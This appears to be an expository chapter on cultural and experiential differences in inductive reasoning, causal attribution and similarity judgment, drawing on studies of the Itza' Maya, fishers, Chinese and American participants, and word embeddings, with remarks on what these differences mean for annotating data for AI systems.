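The maintenance workers also gave reasons like those of the Itza'. Almost all chose the disease of the birches, often because birches are vulnerable and widely planted, which gives a disease more chances to spread. A few said that disease passes more easily from a big tree to a small one, as the Itza' had said about palms. This way of reasoning clearly doesn't require Maya culture.

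But expertise doesn't always produce it, since the taxonomists knew trees very well and mostly chose the diverse pair. Formal education didn't explain the difference either, because experts with college degrees used diversity about as often as those without. Coley and colleagues suspect that how people learned about trees matters. Maintenance workers learned mostly on the job, where they remove and treat diseased trees, while taxonomists are more likely to have studied trees as part of a classification.

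Medin and Atran describe a study in which American birdwatchers, American novices recruited through campus advertisements, and Itza' Maya sorted pictures of 104 birds from the Chicago area and 104 from Guatemala. For the Chicago birds, the correlation with scientific classification was 0.60 for birdwatchers, 0.45 for the Itza' and 0.38 for novices. The Itza' had no training in Western science and did not know these birds, but their sorting matched scientific classification more closely than that of the American novices, who lived in the same area as the birds.

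The diversity effect nearly disappeared in this study. Novices and birdwatchers each chose the more diverse pair 58% of the time, and the Itza' chose it 45% of the time. None of these figures differed reliably from chance or from each other. The 96% for mammals therefore seems to depend partly on the materials, so it isn't a stable measure of how Americans reason about animals. The groups' reasons differed more clearly than their choices did. Novices relied on typicality and diversity and mentioned diversity more often as the task went on, as though they had discovered a strategy. The Itza' and most of the birdwatchers talked about where birds live and what they do.

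### Menominee and majority-culture fishers

The birdwatchers and the Itza' both knew a lot about birds, but they lived in very different places and knew different species. Medin and Atran report a closer comparison between two groups of fishing experts in the same region of rural Wisconsin, one from the Menominee, a Native American people, and the other from the European-American majority. Both groups relied mainly on ecological and causal reasoning, and neither showed typicality or diversity effects.

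The Menominee fishers, however, were much more likely to sort fish by their ecology, and this difference held across a broad range of expertise. The majority-culture fishers evidently had ecological knowledge, since they used it to reason about the fish, but they relied on it less when sorting them. A gap in expertise therefore probably doesn't explain the difference in sorting, which could still come from different experiences with fish or different purposes. The Menominee also rated the sturgeon as a better example of a fish than the majority-culture fishers did. Sturgeon were once a major food for the Menominee, some of whom regard the fish as sacred, and the tribe holds a sturgeon ceremony each spring.

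The sturgeon also illustrates a problem with the similarity-coverage model, which assumes that typical members of a category resemble many other members. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate how well 48 trees represented the category "tree". Average similarity to other trees did not determine either group's ratings. According to Medin and Atran, the experts judged trees against an ideal, giving higher ratings to tall trees with few undesirable characteristics, while the best predictor of the novices' ratings was how often a tree's name appears in print. The animals that the Itza' considered the truest mammals, such as the jaguar, were likewise impressive and important to them rather than average.

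Differences in ecological reasoning appear in childhood too. When Medin's research group tested American children, Native American children of every age showed clear evidence of ecological reasoning, as did older rural children from the majority culture, but urban children did not. Experience seems to matter as well as culture. Young urban children also tend to base their inferences about other animals mainly on humans, perhaps because humans are the only animal they know well. Urban Japanese children who had raised goldfish were less likely to do this.

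### An expectation that students and the Itza' share

Some inferences hardly differed even between populations with different experience. Coley and colleagues asked students at Northwestern University how likely a property of one category was to extend to a broader one, such as whether all fish have a certain enzyme if all trout have it. The Itza' answered similar questions about diseases, such as whether a disease that can affect all green agoutis (a kind of rodent) can affect all other agoutis. The two groups' patterns were nearly identical. Both generalized confidently to categories such as trout or oak, and much less confidently to broader ones such as fish or tree.

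This was unexpected because the students knew little about living things. When the researchers showed Northwestern students the names of 80 trees, fewer than half had heard of alder or linden, though both were common near the campus. Earlier research had also found that American students' knowledge centred on broader categories, such as "tree" and "fish". The Northwestern students seem to have expected oaks to share hidden properties without knowing much about oaks.

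Names like "red oak" could have taught them to expect this, since such a name identifies red oaks as a kind of oak and could mark "oak" as the category that matters. But Medin and Atran found the same pattern where the names gave no such clue, as with poodles and dogs. They argue that people everywhere may assume that each basic kind of living thing has a hidden nature that causes its typical features. If so, this assumption is a better candidate for a shared prior than anything in the diversity results, because two populations with very different experience generalized in the same way. The evidence is still limited, since students and elders could have come to the same expectation in different ways.

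In *Folkbiological reasoning from a cross-cultural developmental perspective*, Waxman, Medin and Ross also found similarities across communities in how people reason about inheritance. They tested children aged 4 to 10 and adults in four American communities: rural Native American, rural majority-culture, suburban and urban. Participants heard about an animal born to one kind of parent and raised by another, and judged which kind it would take after. Biology strongly influenced their answers in every community and at every age, but Waxman and colleagues conclude that cultural beliefs also shape children's early ideas about what makes an animal the kind it is.

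### When disease follows the food chain

Coley and colleagues emphasize that the diversity questions have no obviously correct answer. Suppose a disease infects herring and passes to whatever eats them. Someone who generalizes by kind would expect to find it in sardines, while someone who generalizes along the food chain would expect to find it in the seals that eat the herring, and would be right. If the property were instead an enzyme that herring and sardines inherited from a shared ancestor, generalizing by kind would work better.

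Commercial fishermen make a similar distinction. In an experiment described by Coley, Shafto and colleagues, Shafto and Coley told fishermen and undergraduates that two sea creatures shared either an unspecified property or a disease, and asked which other creatures would have it. The undergraduates generalized mainly by kind in both cases. The fishermen also generalized by kind for the unspecified property, but they expected the disease more often in predators of the infected animals than in other creatures. They did not expect it to spread from predators to prey, which suggests they thought animals could catch it by eating infected ones.

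The fishermen used different relations for different properties, so a single fixed bias does not describe them. In the Itza' study, every diversity question about mammals concerned a disease, which could easily make someone think about contact and diet. Disease is not really a blank property to a person who knows how it spreads. *Cognition is … Fundamentally Cultural*, a review of research on culture and thought, cites work on inductive reasoning as a case where psychologists drew wrong conclusions by ignoring what people were reasoning about. But the property cannot explain everything, because people in the bird study answered questions about diseases much as they answered questions about enzymes or "little things inside".

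Students can also reason ecologically if something prompts them to. When Medin and Atran's group tested undergraduates individually and asked them to justify their answers about mammals, the diversity effect became much weaker, and some students mentioned the animals' range and numbers. In another study, students thought monkeys were more likely to share an enzyme with bananas than with mice, presumably because they know monkeys eat bananas. Medin and Atran propose that people use whatever knowledge comes to mind easily and leads to a useful conclusion. They admit this account is so general that it would be hard to disprove.

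People may fall back on similarity when they can't use more specific knowledge. Coley, Shafto and colleagues report some evidence for this from music, where participants rated inferences about which composers use a certain technique. When experts had to answer quickly, they preferred the inferences that the similarity-coverage model predicts to be strong, rating them 4.24 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.02 for the weak ones. They did not reliably show this preference when they had time to think. Only 11 experts took part in each condition, and nobody has run the same test with the Itza'.

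The diversity effect also depends partly on the belief that the examples were not chosen at random, according to *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*. A helpful teacher who wants to show that a disease affects all mammals might choose cows and squirrels, because cows and horses would suggest that only large grazing animals get it. If someone merely came across the two animals, we can infer less from the pair. People used to school exercises might treat the pair as a deliberate hint, while hunters might treat it as a report of what someone found in the forest, but the Itza' study did not test this. The same paper notes that researchers have found the diversity effect in adults in China and Korea as well as in the United States, Belgium and Australia, so the difference between the students and the Itza' is not a general difference between Western and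 non-Western people.

Differences in what people know about animals and how they interpret the question could explain most of that contrast, without any difference in their priors. The tree experts are the best evidence for this, because Americans with practical experience answered like the Itza'. It is harder to explain by knowledge alone why the two groups of Wisconsin fishers sorted differently. Since the diseases were imaginary, nobody could check whose predictions were most accurate. But a developer who used the students' answers as an answer key would mark the Itza' elders and the park workers wrong, even though both groups probably knew more than the students about the living things.

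## Explaining behaviour by the person or by the situation

People look for causes of one another's behaviour, as the Itza' woman looked for a cause when she thought of a bat infecting both a tapir and a squirrel. What someone does usually fits more than one explanation. A dispositional attribution explains behaviour by the person's traits, such as laziness or generosity. A situational attribution explains it by the circumstances, such as a deadline or an illness in the family. Many psychologists think that Americans rely more on dispositions than East Asians do, and they have tested this with news reports, surveys and cartoons of fish.

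### A worker who is always late

Suppose a warehouse worker has arrived late every day for three weeks. Ruth, one of the managers, thinks he is careless about time and proposes a formal warning. Paul, another manager, suspects that the worker's bus runs late and proposes starting the worker's shift half an hour later. If the bus is the cause, a warning won't help, and the worker could lose his job because of a late bus. If he is careless, he may arrive late for the later shift too.

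Three weeks of lateness fits both explanations about equally well, so Ruth and Paul are in much the same position as the two people who disagreed about the dax. Suppose Ruth gives carelessness a probability of 0.7 and the bus 0.3, and Paul does the reverse.

Ruth and Paul then learn that a colleague who takes the same bus is late on the same days. Suppose the probability of this is 0.1 if the worker is careless and 0.8 if the bus runs late. Ruth's probability that the bus is to blame rises to 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.77, and Paul's rises to 0.56 / 0.59, or about 0.95. Both should prefer to change the shift. But in practice Ruth might never hear about the colleague, because a manager who feels sure that a worker is careless has little reason to ask who else takes his bus.

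People who agree on the cause may still disagree on the remedy. Paul could blame the bus and still think a warning is fair, because the worker could catch an earlier bus. That would be a value judgment about what the worker owes his employer.

A manager might also ask a chatbot what to do. If most of the people who rate its answers think like Ruth, they will probably prefer answers that recommend a warning, and the chatbot may then recommend warnings to managers who know nothing about the buses. Researchers have given attribution tests to language models as well as to people.

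### Fish, newspapers and murders

In *Culture and cause* (1994), the psychologists Morris and Peng argued that people explain behaviour using implicit theories, which they acquire through experience and socialization. They expected a theory centred on dispositions to be more widespread in individualist cultures, such as the United States, than in collectivist ones, such as China. Such a theory would act as a learned prior.

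Their first study used animations of a blue fish near a group of other fish. Sometimes the blue fish joined the group, and sometimes it swam away or the group caught up with it. American and Chinese students rated how far internal causes, such as the fish's intention to move, and external causes, such as guidance from the other fish, influenced its movements. The Americans gave internal causes higher ratings than the Chinese did. When geometric shapes replaced the fish, the two groups of students gave similar ratings, so Morris and Peng concluded that the cultural difference was limited to social events.

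"Internal" is broader than "dispositional", since wanting to leave a group is not a trait. But the fish have an advantage over real people as test material, because participants have no history with this particular fish, so differences in what they know about it can't explain their answers.

The second study compared how English-language and Chinese-language newspapers explained the same crimes. The English-language reports put more emphasis on the person's disposition, and the Chinese-language reports put more on the situation. This is evidence about ordinary writing, which language models learn from, and not just about how students answer psychologists. It also suggests one way the difference could persist, because each newspaper's readers would see one kind of explanation more often than the other.

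In the third study, people rated possible causes of recent murders. According to *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Chinese respondents were more likely to point to situational factors such as stress or pressure from society, while Americans were more likely to point to the murderer's personality or mental illness. The groups also differed on whether the murders might not have happened in other circumstances. These judgments matter because someone who thinks different circumstances would have prevented a murder has a reason to look for remedies beyond punishing or treating the murderer.

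In a 1999 review, Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan found that people in many cultures, including East Asian ones, explain behaviour by dispositions, so these results do not mean that Chinese people lack the idea of a disposition. They concluded that East Asians and Westerners differ mainly because East Asians believe more strongly that context matters. East Asians are less prone than Westerners to the correspondence bias, the tendency to infer a trait from behaviour that the situation could explain, but only when the constraints of the situation are easy to notice.

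East Asians also tend to see dispositions as more changeable, according to the same review. Someone who holds that view could agree with Ruth that the worker is careless and still propose a mentor instead of a warning. So the remedy people choose depends both on whether they blame a trait and on whether they think it can change.

Many later versions of the fish task can't detect the pattern that Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan describe, because they use a single scale with an internal cause at one end and an external cause at the other. People who think both causes are strong have to mark the middle, and so do people who think both are weak. If Chinese participants believe in dispositions as much as Americans do but give more weight to situations, this scale will make them seem to believe in dispositions less. A recent replication with adults by Cao and colleagues nevertheless found differences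 similar to those in the 1994 study.

### Children in the United States and China

If people learn implicit theories as they grow up, differences should appear during childhood. *Cognitive diversity in context* (Carstensen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested children aged 3 to 12 over video calls, in English or Mandarin. After exclusions, the sample was 108 American and 117 Chinese children.

The children saw four short stories. In each one, two characters jumped into a pool, but neither would play on a bicycle. The experimenter asked about each character, for example whether Kelly stayed off the bicycle because she is the kind of person who gets scared or because the bicycle is dangerous. Both characters avoided the bicycle, which is evidence for the situational explanation, just as the second late worker was evidence for the bus. In an earlier study with this design, American 6-year-olds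 largely neglected such evidence and chose the two kinds of explanation equally often.

The American children gave an average of 0.58 situational explanations, and the Chinese children gave 0.82. The average increased with age in both countries, so American children do not seem to become more likely to explain behaviour by the person as they grow up, at least on this task. Older children may make better use of the evidence in the stories.

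The Chinese children may have expected situations to matter more from the start, or they may have paid more attention to the fact that both characters behaved alike. Only the first would be a difference in priors. Stories in which the evidence favours neither explanation would help to distinguish the two, since a child's answer would then depend more on what the child already assumed.

Carstensen and colleagues recruited many of the families through contacts at large universities, so neither sample represents its country. A general contrast between the two cultures also would not predict some of the children's choices. When choosing a digital sticker, 76% of the Chinese children picked the one with a unique colour, compared with 61% of the Americans. Earlier research with adults had found that Americans preferred uniqueness more strongly.

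### Can pictures change how people explain behaviour?

The Chinese students who matched words differently in Chinese and English seemed able to pair things in either of two ways. Researchers who study cultural priming test whether pictures can cause a similar switch. Priming means showing people something that brings certain ideas to mind before they do a task.

In 1997, Hong, Chiu and Kung showed students in Hong Kong eight pictures of either Chinese icons (such as the Great Wall), American icons (such as Mickey Mouse) or natural scenes. The students then saw one fish swimming in front of a group of fish and rated, on a 12-point scale, whether the group was chasing it or it was leading the group. Those who had seen American icons favoured the internal explanation, that the fish was leading, more than those who had seen Chinese icons (7.22 against 6.28). This suggested that the students were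 bicultural, meaning that they had learned two cultures' ways of interpreting events and could switch between them.

Two papers published in 2025 returned to this experiment and came to opposite conclusions. Wang and colleagues tested 107 students in Hong Kong, 272 students in mainland China, and 258 mainland adults born before the country began opening its economy in 1978. Participants rated how much they liked eight pictures and, if the pictures showed cultural icons, named the country that each one symbolized. They then answered five questions about each of two fish cartoons. Their average scores for internal explanations, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows:

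| Pictures shown first | Hong Kong students | Mainland students | Mainland adults born before 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American icons | 3.24 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| Nature | 3.07 | 3.20 | 2.93 |
| Chinese icons | 2.70 | 2.96 | 2.89 |

The pictures had a clear effect on both groups of students but no reliable effect on the older adults. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the older adults having grown up with much less exposure to Western culture. They acknowledge that older people might also respond less to priming of any kind.

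*Are Hong Kongese still bicultural?* (Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales, 2025) reports six experiments with a total of 2,671 people in Hong Kong. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales preregistered all their experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Each experiment used one picture of a fish in front of a group, the 12-point scale, and an open question about why the fish was there.

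The table gives each effect as a standardized difference, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A positive number means people gave more internal explanations after Western pictures than after Chinese ones, as the theory predicts.

| Experiment | Participants | Number | Materials | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students | 369 | The 1997 icons, in English | 0.07 |
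| 2 | Students | 434 | Newer icons, choice of language | −0.29 |
| 3 | Adults aged 30 or over | 330 | As in experiment 2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | Adults aged 18 to 39 | 565 | Front fish in a different colour | 0.08 |
| 5 | People aged 18 to 25 | 451 | As in experiment 4, in English | −0.17 |
| 6 | Adults aged 18 to 65 | 522 | As in experiment 4, in Chinese | 0.00 |

Several of these changes gave the effect a better chance to appear. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales included older adults because they had grown up under British rule or soon after it, when Hong Kong may have been more bicultural. They changed the colour of the front fish because an earlier study had found priming only when the individual stood out from the group. None of these changes produced the predicted effect, and in experiment 2 the Chinese pictures reliably increased internal explanations.

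The pooled effect was −0.04, compared with 0.38 in 1997. Its standard error implies a 95% interval from about −0.13 to 0.06. Each experiment had a 70% to 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. If the effect were still that large, the chance of all six experiments missing it would be roughly 1 in 30,000.

Wang and colleagues found an effect of 1.48 among Hong Kong students, almost four times the original. Each of their three groups had only about 36 people, and effects detected in small samples are often overestimates. But chance is a less convincing explanation for the effect of 1.06 among mainland students, whose sample was much larger. Participants who had just named the country in each picture might have guessed what the researchers expected, though the older adults had also named the countries and their answers hardly changed.

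Differences in method could explain part of the conflict. Wang and colleagues averaged ten answers for each person, which gives a steadier measure than a single rating. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales restricted their samples to local people, while Wang and colleagues report no such restriction for the students they recruited at a Hong Kong university. If many of those students came from the mainland, the Hong Kong result might partly repeat the mainland one.

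Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales doubt that the original effect was a false positive, because other studies in the early 2000s also found it. They think it more likely that Hong Kong has changed. The share of people aged 18 to 29 who identified as broadly Chinese fell from 31.6% in 1997 to 8.1% in 2021, and participants in all six experiments gave more internal explanations than the students of 1997 had. They acknowledge that this account is speculative, and it is hard to reconcile with the strong effect that Wang and colleagues found in Hong Kong. In the 1997 experiment, everyone in a class saw the same pictures, so a difference between classes could have looked like an effect of the pictures.

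For Hong Kong, the six experiments are much stronger evidence than the one small study. No comparable set of replications has tested the mainland result, so it remains plausible but uncertain.

If Wang and colleagues are right, many young Chinese people have two ways of explaining behaviour, and a few pictures can make them favour one. Annotators' labels might then depend on what they saw beforehand as well as on the language they worked in. If Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales are right about Hong Kong, labels from there should be less sensitive to such details. Even so, people's ways of explaining behaviour could still change over time. The rise in internal explanations since 1997 may reflect a generational change, although the samples and the fish pictures also changed.

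### Floating wood and broken glass

The psychologists Andrea Bender and Sieghard Beller have raised the separate problem that small changes to a question can create or hide a difference between cultures. In *Probing the Cultural Constitution of Causal Cognition* (2016), they note that researchers who find such differences disagree about their cause. Morris and Peng attribute them to implicit theories, while others attribute them to the language of the question and the choice of event.

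Wood floats on water because it is less dense than water, so the two contribute equally. In *How contrast situations affect the assignment of causality in symmetric physical settings*, Beller and Bender (2015) made German students choose one of them as the main cause, and 68% chose the wood. That share rose to 90% when the question first mentioned that a piece of coal sinks in water, and fell to 33% when it instead mentioned that wood sinks in oil. Changing one sentence that was irrelevant to the physics shifted the answers of similar students by 57 percentage points, a larger gap than many studies find between countries.

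The case of the late worker shows how this might happen with people. Ruth will think about what is different about him if she hears that everyone else arrives on time, and about what is different about the warehouse if she hears that he was punctual in his last job. Both facts are relevant evidence, unlike the coal, but a questionnaire that mentions only one will push people towards one kind of explanation.

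Grammar also influences how people assign responsibility. In *Agents and Patients in Physical Settings*, Bender and Beller (2017) asked 93 students in Germany and 179 people in Tonga, mostly high school students, to divide responsibility for wood floating on water between the wood and the water, using a sliding scale. On average, the Germans gave the wood 62% and the Tongans gave it 32%. The Germans gave it 70% when the sentence put the wood first and 55% when it put the water first. The Tongans gave it 40% when the verb was like "float" and 24% when it was like "carry", which in Tongan requires a special marker on the word for water.

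The Germans gave the wood more responsibility than the Tongans did under every one of these wordings, so language does not explain the whole difference, but it greatly affects its size. Comparing the German sentences that put the water first with the Tongan "float" sentences gives a gap of 15 percentage points, while comparing the German sentences that put the wood first with the Tongan "carry" sentences gives a gap of 46.

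The event being explained matters at least as much. When a sentence mentioned a man breaking a glass, large majorities in both groups chose the man over the glass as the cause. When it said only that the glass breaks, 66% of the Germans but 18% of the Tongans attributed this to the glass. Most of the Tongans chose an unknown person or thing instead. A study that used only the first sentence would have found that Germans and Tongans explain events alike.

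The results also don't fit a single scale from individualist to collectivist cultures. For *Weighing Up Physical Causes* (2009), Beller, Bender and Song asked people in three countries what makes objects float. Germans tended to choose the object and Tongans the water, while Chinese participants had no clear preference. The conclusion that culture affects only social explanations has not held up well either. *Causal Cognition and Culture* (Bender, Beller and Medin, 2017) describes a later experiment in which Chinese participants gave more external causes than Americans for three of eight physical events. Formal education in physics seemed to remove this difference, which suggests that the difference came from what people had learned.

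A percentage from one attribution question is therefore weak evidence of how much a population explains behaviour by disposition in general. This does not refute Morris and Peng, who used newspaper reports and explanations of murders as well as judgments about fish. But a developer who collects explanations in several languages could easily mistake an effect of translation for a difference between annotators.

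### Accidents and blame

Explaining why someone did something is often a step towards deciding whether to blame them. In many Western societies, the law and everyday morality treat accidents as less serious than deliberate harm. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016), by the anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues, tested how widely people share this view by comparing eight small-scale societies, ranging from hunter-gatherers to herders and small farmers, with one urban and one rural Western society. People in all ten considered intentions and mitigating circumstances to some degree, but how much they did so, and for which kinds of wrongdoing, varied greatly between societies.

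Beliefs about other people's minds may be one reason. Bender and colleagues describe communities, including some in Samoa and elsewhere in the Pacific, where people are reluctant to guess what others think or feel, especially when explaining those people's actions. People who consider intentions unknowable, or think it improper to speculate about them, are likely to hold someone responsible for harm even after accepting that it was an accident. They seem to give an action's outcome more weight than the person's reasons for it.

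Whether someone is to blame is a separate question from whether their disposition or their situation explains what they did. Two people could agree that a man knocked over a neighbour's lamp by accident because the room was dark, and still disagree about whether he did wrong. Their disagreement would be about values. If they disagreed about whether he meant to do it, the difference could lie in their inductive biases. If annotators only label his behaviour "wrong" or "not wrong", their labels don't show which kind of disagreement they had.

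## Judging how similar two things are

Psychologists often explain generalization by similarity, as the similarity-coverage model does. If two populations differ in what they find similar, they will generalize differently from the same examples. But a question about how similar two things are is incomplete unless it specifies in what respect to compare them, and people may fill that in differently.

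### Similar in what respect?

Nelson Goodman, the philosopher who invented "grue", made this objection in "Seven Strictures on Similarity", which later appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). Any two things share some property, so saying that they do is uninformative. Counting shared properties doesn't help either, if every set of things counts as a property. Suppose the world contains only a cow, a chicken and some grass. The cow and the chicken share two sets, one with just those two and one with all three. The cow and the grass also share two sets. In a world of *n* things, every pair shares 2^(*n*−2) sets, so by this count all pairs are equally similar.

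Goodman argued that even if we count only the properties that matter, which ones those are depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, a bystander may group suitcases by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination. In another of his examples, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water coloured red with vegetable dye. The first two look more alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person has good reason to group the first with the third.

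Goodman argued that once we say in what respect two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. Calling the first and third glasses similar in containing water just means that both contain water. He therefore denied that similarity could justify predictions. The future will certainly resemble the past in some way, but, as with the emeralds, we can't tell from that which way. He suggested that our habits of prediction may fix our standards of similarity, rather than the reverse. On that view, a similarity rating records someone's inductive bias but doesn't explain it.

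In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) took the objection seriously but thought similarity was still a usable concept. They argued that comparing two things determines the respects in which they are compared, and does so in systematic ways that psychologists can study. People's similarity ratings also agree fairly well, which would be surprising if similarity were completely open-ended.

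The respects in which people compare things change with context, age and knowledge. In one experiment that Medin and colleagues cite, people judged a snake and a raccoon much more similar when the context was pets than when there was no context. A five-year-old asked how a cloud is like a sponge typically says both are round and fluffy, while an adult says both hold water and release it later. Novices sort physics problems by surface features, while experts sort them by the principles involved. Some differences in similarity judgments therefore come from what people have learned, as they seemed to with the tree experts.

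Medin and colleagues also suggest that raters may agree because they and the researchers share unstated assumptions about which features are relevant. The experiments would then never reveal other features people might use, and agreement between American students and American researchers would be weak evidence of how anyone else judges similarity.

### Putting weights on features

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, proposed a model that makes such assumptions explicit. It describes each thing as a set of features. If *A* and *B* are the features of things *a* and *b*, their similarity is:

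S(*a*, *b*) = θ f(*A* ∩ *B*) − α f(*A* − *B*) − β f(*B* − *A*)

*A* ∩ *B* is the set of features the two things share, *A* − *B* is the set only *a* has, and *B* − *A* is the set only *b* has. The function f measures how salient, or prominent, a set of features is. The weights θ, α and β, which are never negative, set how much shared features add to similarity and how much unshared features subtract from it.

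Suppose the cow has the features "animal" and "in the meadow", the chicken has "animal" and "in the yard", and the grass has "plant" and "in the meadow". Let θ be 1, and α and β both 0.5. Persons A and B, who disagreed about the dax, accept all these facts, but A finds the kind of thing more salient and B finds the place more salient. For A, the similarity of the cow and the chicken is 3 − (0.5 × 1) − (0.5 × 1) = 2. The other scores follow in the same way:

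| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Salience of "animal" and "plant" | 3 | 1 |
| Salience of "in the meadow" and "in the yard" | 1 | 3 |
| Similarity of cow and chicken | 2 | −2 |
| Similarity of cow and grass | −2 | 2 |

The scale has no meaningful zero, so only the order of the scores and the gaps between them matter. A puts the chicken closer to the cow, and B puts the grass closer.

Two people can also disagree when every feature is equally salient to both of them. Suppose they know six features that cows and horses share and three that are unique to each animal. For two kinds of beetle, they know only three shared features and one unique to each. If every feature has a salience of 1 and the weights stay as before, the cow and the horse score 6 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 3, and the beetles score 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. Someone who gives unshared features the same weight as shared ones, with α and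 β both 1, gets 0 for the cow and the horse and 1 for the beetles, and so thinks the beetles are more similar.

Because α and β can differ, similarity in the model can depend on the order of comparison. Tversky reported that people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. The model predicts this if people give more weight to the unshared features of whichever country comes first, because China has more features they find salient. Two researchers who present the same pairs in opposite orders could therefore get different ratings.

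Tversky also doubted that similarity behaves like distance on a map. If it did, two countries that were both very similar to Cuba would have to be fairly similar to each other. But Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, while Jamaica was not at all similar to Russia. The respect in which the countries are compared changes from geography to politics, as Goodman's objection would lead us to expect.

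The model does not explain where the features come from. *On the similarity of features*, a critique of Tversky's approach, argues that people identify features by judging similarity in the first place, so nobody can define the features in advance or independently of context. Tversky thought that a list of features comes from an earlier process, in which people select what is relevant to the task from everything they know. The formula can express exactly how A and B differ, but B notices the meadow because of that earlier process.

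### What people call a container

People might disagree about what to call things and still agree about which are alike. Barbara Malt, Steven Sloman and colleagues (1999) tested this in *Knowing versus Naming* with 60 common household containers, such as bottles and jars. Speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese named the containers and sorted them by similarity. The groups formed by shared names differed quite a lot between languages, and those in one language did not simply subdivide those in another. Yet speakers of all three languages judged similarity in much the same way.

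An object's name can depend on history. A new plastic container may take the name of the glass one it replaced, or a manufacturer may choose a name that people keep using. Speakers learn these names whether or not they would have grouped the objects that way themselves.

Naming data therefore can't replace similarity data. Suppose one language has a single word for bottles and jars, while another has two. A program that inferred similarity from names would wrongly predict that speakers of the first language see no difference between a bottle and a jar, even though they would show that they do if asked to compare the two.

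Differences in naming can also be mistaken for uncertainty about what an object is. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) mentions a picture of a clothes hanger that people named in several languages. All the Spanish speakers called it "percha" and 77% of the English speakers called it a "hanger", but only 33% of the Italian speakers gave the most common Italian answer, "appendino". This probably doesn't mean that Italians are unsure what a hanger is.

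People from different cultures sometimes judge similarity differently. In the flower experiment by Norenzayan and colleagues, European Americans and East Asians differed about similarity but agreed about membership, almost the reverse of the result with containers. The materials may explain the contrast. With the drawings, people had to choose between a rule and a resemblance. Real containers vary in many ways at once, and their shape often goes with their use, so people who weight the features differently can still reach similar answers.

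### Different penguins

People can also use the same word for the same animals but think of those animals differently. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate how similar animals were and to judge which features each animal had. They did the same for politicians, then used statistical clustering to estimate how many distinct concepts people had for each word.

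Celeste Kidd, the study's senior author, told Scientific American in *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* that two people chosen at random have only about a 12% chance of sharing a concept of a penguin. If all the concepts were equally common, there would be about eight, because two people would then match one time in eight. If some are more common than others, there must be more than eight.

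The figure depends on how finely the clustering divides people, and it doesn't show how far apart the concepts are. Two people who disagree about one feature of penguins may agree about nearly everything else. The disagreements Kidd describes are often modest. People differ over whether penguins are heavy, probably because few have lifted one. Someone who has studied anatomy may think they are light because birds have light skeletons. According to Medical Xpress (2023), people also disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Most agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but people disagreed about whether he is interesting.

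People's similarity judgments differ partly because their experiences differ, and perhaps partly because they interpret the question differently. A penguin is heavy for a bird but light for a zoo animal, so whether it counts as "heavy" depends on what it is compared with, just as whether two things count as "similar" depends on the respect in which they are compared. In *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019) found that people are unaware that others do not always share their concepts. Annotators who interpret a question differently are therefore unlikely to notice that it is ambiguous, and may never report it.

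Averaging does not solve the problem. Marti and colleagues cite a 1963 paper by Tucker and Messick, who warned that the "average person" in a set of ratings may resemble none of the people who gave them. The scores of A and B are an extreme case, because they average 0 both for the cow and the chicken and for the cow and the grass. A system that matched these averages would treat the two pairs as equally similar, although A and B both think one pair is much more similar than the other.

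### Comparing languages by computer

Asking people about thousands of words in dozens of languages would be very expensive, so researchers have instead compared languages using word embeddings. A word's embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from the words that tend to appear near it, so words that appear in similar surroundings get similar numbers.

Thompson and colleagues used embeddings from Wikipedia to compare 1,010 meanings in 41 languages from 10 language families. For each meaning and each pair of languages, they found the 100 words closest to the word for that meaning in one language, and correlated their closeness to it with the closeness of their translations in the other language. They repeated this in the opposite direction and averaged the two correlations to get a score they call semantic alignment. For example, the nearest neighbours of "beautiful" in English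 include "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). Their French translations are much less close to "beau" (0.22, 0.32 and 0.20), which lowers the alignment.

These scores agree only modestly with people's judgments. Their correlation with human ratings of how closely words match in translation was 0.33 for 201 Dutch and English pairs, and 0.29 for 192 Japanese and English pairs. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. When Thompson and colleagues averaged the Dutch and English results over whole subjects, such as animals or the body, the correlation rose to 0.60, so the measure is a better guide to broad subjects than to particular words.

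Alignment was higher between languages whose speakers had more similar cultures, based on 92 traits such as how people get their food and how they organize marriage, even after controlling for geographic distance and the languages' shared ancestry. The differences are therefore not just noise, but they could reflect what people write about as well as how they think. For example, Wikipedia editors in one country might write about dogs as pets while editors in another write about them as working animals, even if both groups would agree on which animals dogs resemble.

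Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, reduced this problem by analysing English essays alongside Wikipedia articles in 35 languages. The essays were written for an English test by 38,500 native speakers of the same languages. They all responded to the same set of prompts in English, so the researchers did not have to translate anything. For all 35 languages, essays by people with the same native language were more alike than essays by people with different ones. The effect was smaller in high-scoring essays. Lewis and colleagues think that writers carry associations over from their native language, as a kind of "semantic accent". Writers who share a native language often share schools and surroundings too, so their essays may also use similar examples.

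Yang and Baayen (2025), in *Comparing the semantic structures of lexicon of Mandarin and English*, compared the embeddings of about 2,150 words in Mandarin and as many in English, which they had sorted by hand into 21 categories. The two languages' embeddings were similar in how they separated nouns, verbs and adjectives, and concrete words from abstract ones. They also rotated one language's embeddings to fit the other's as closely as possible, which let them trace subtler differences.

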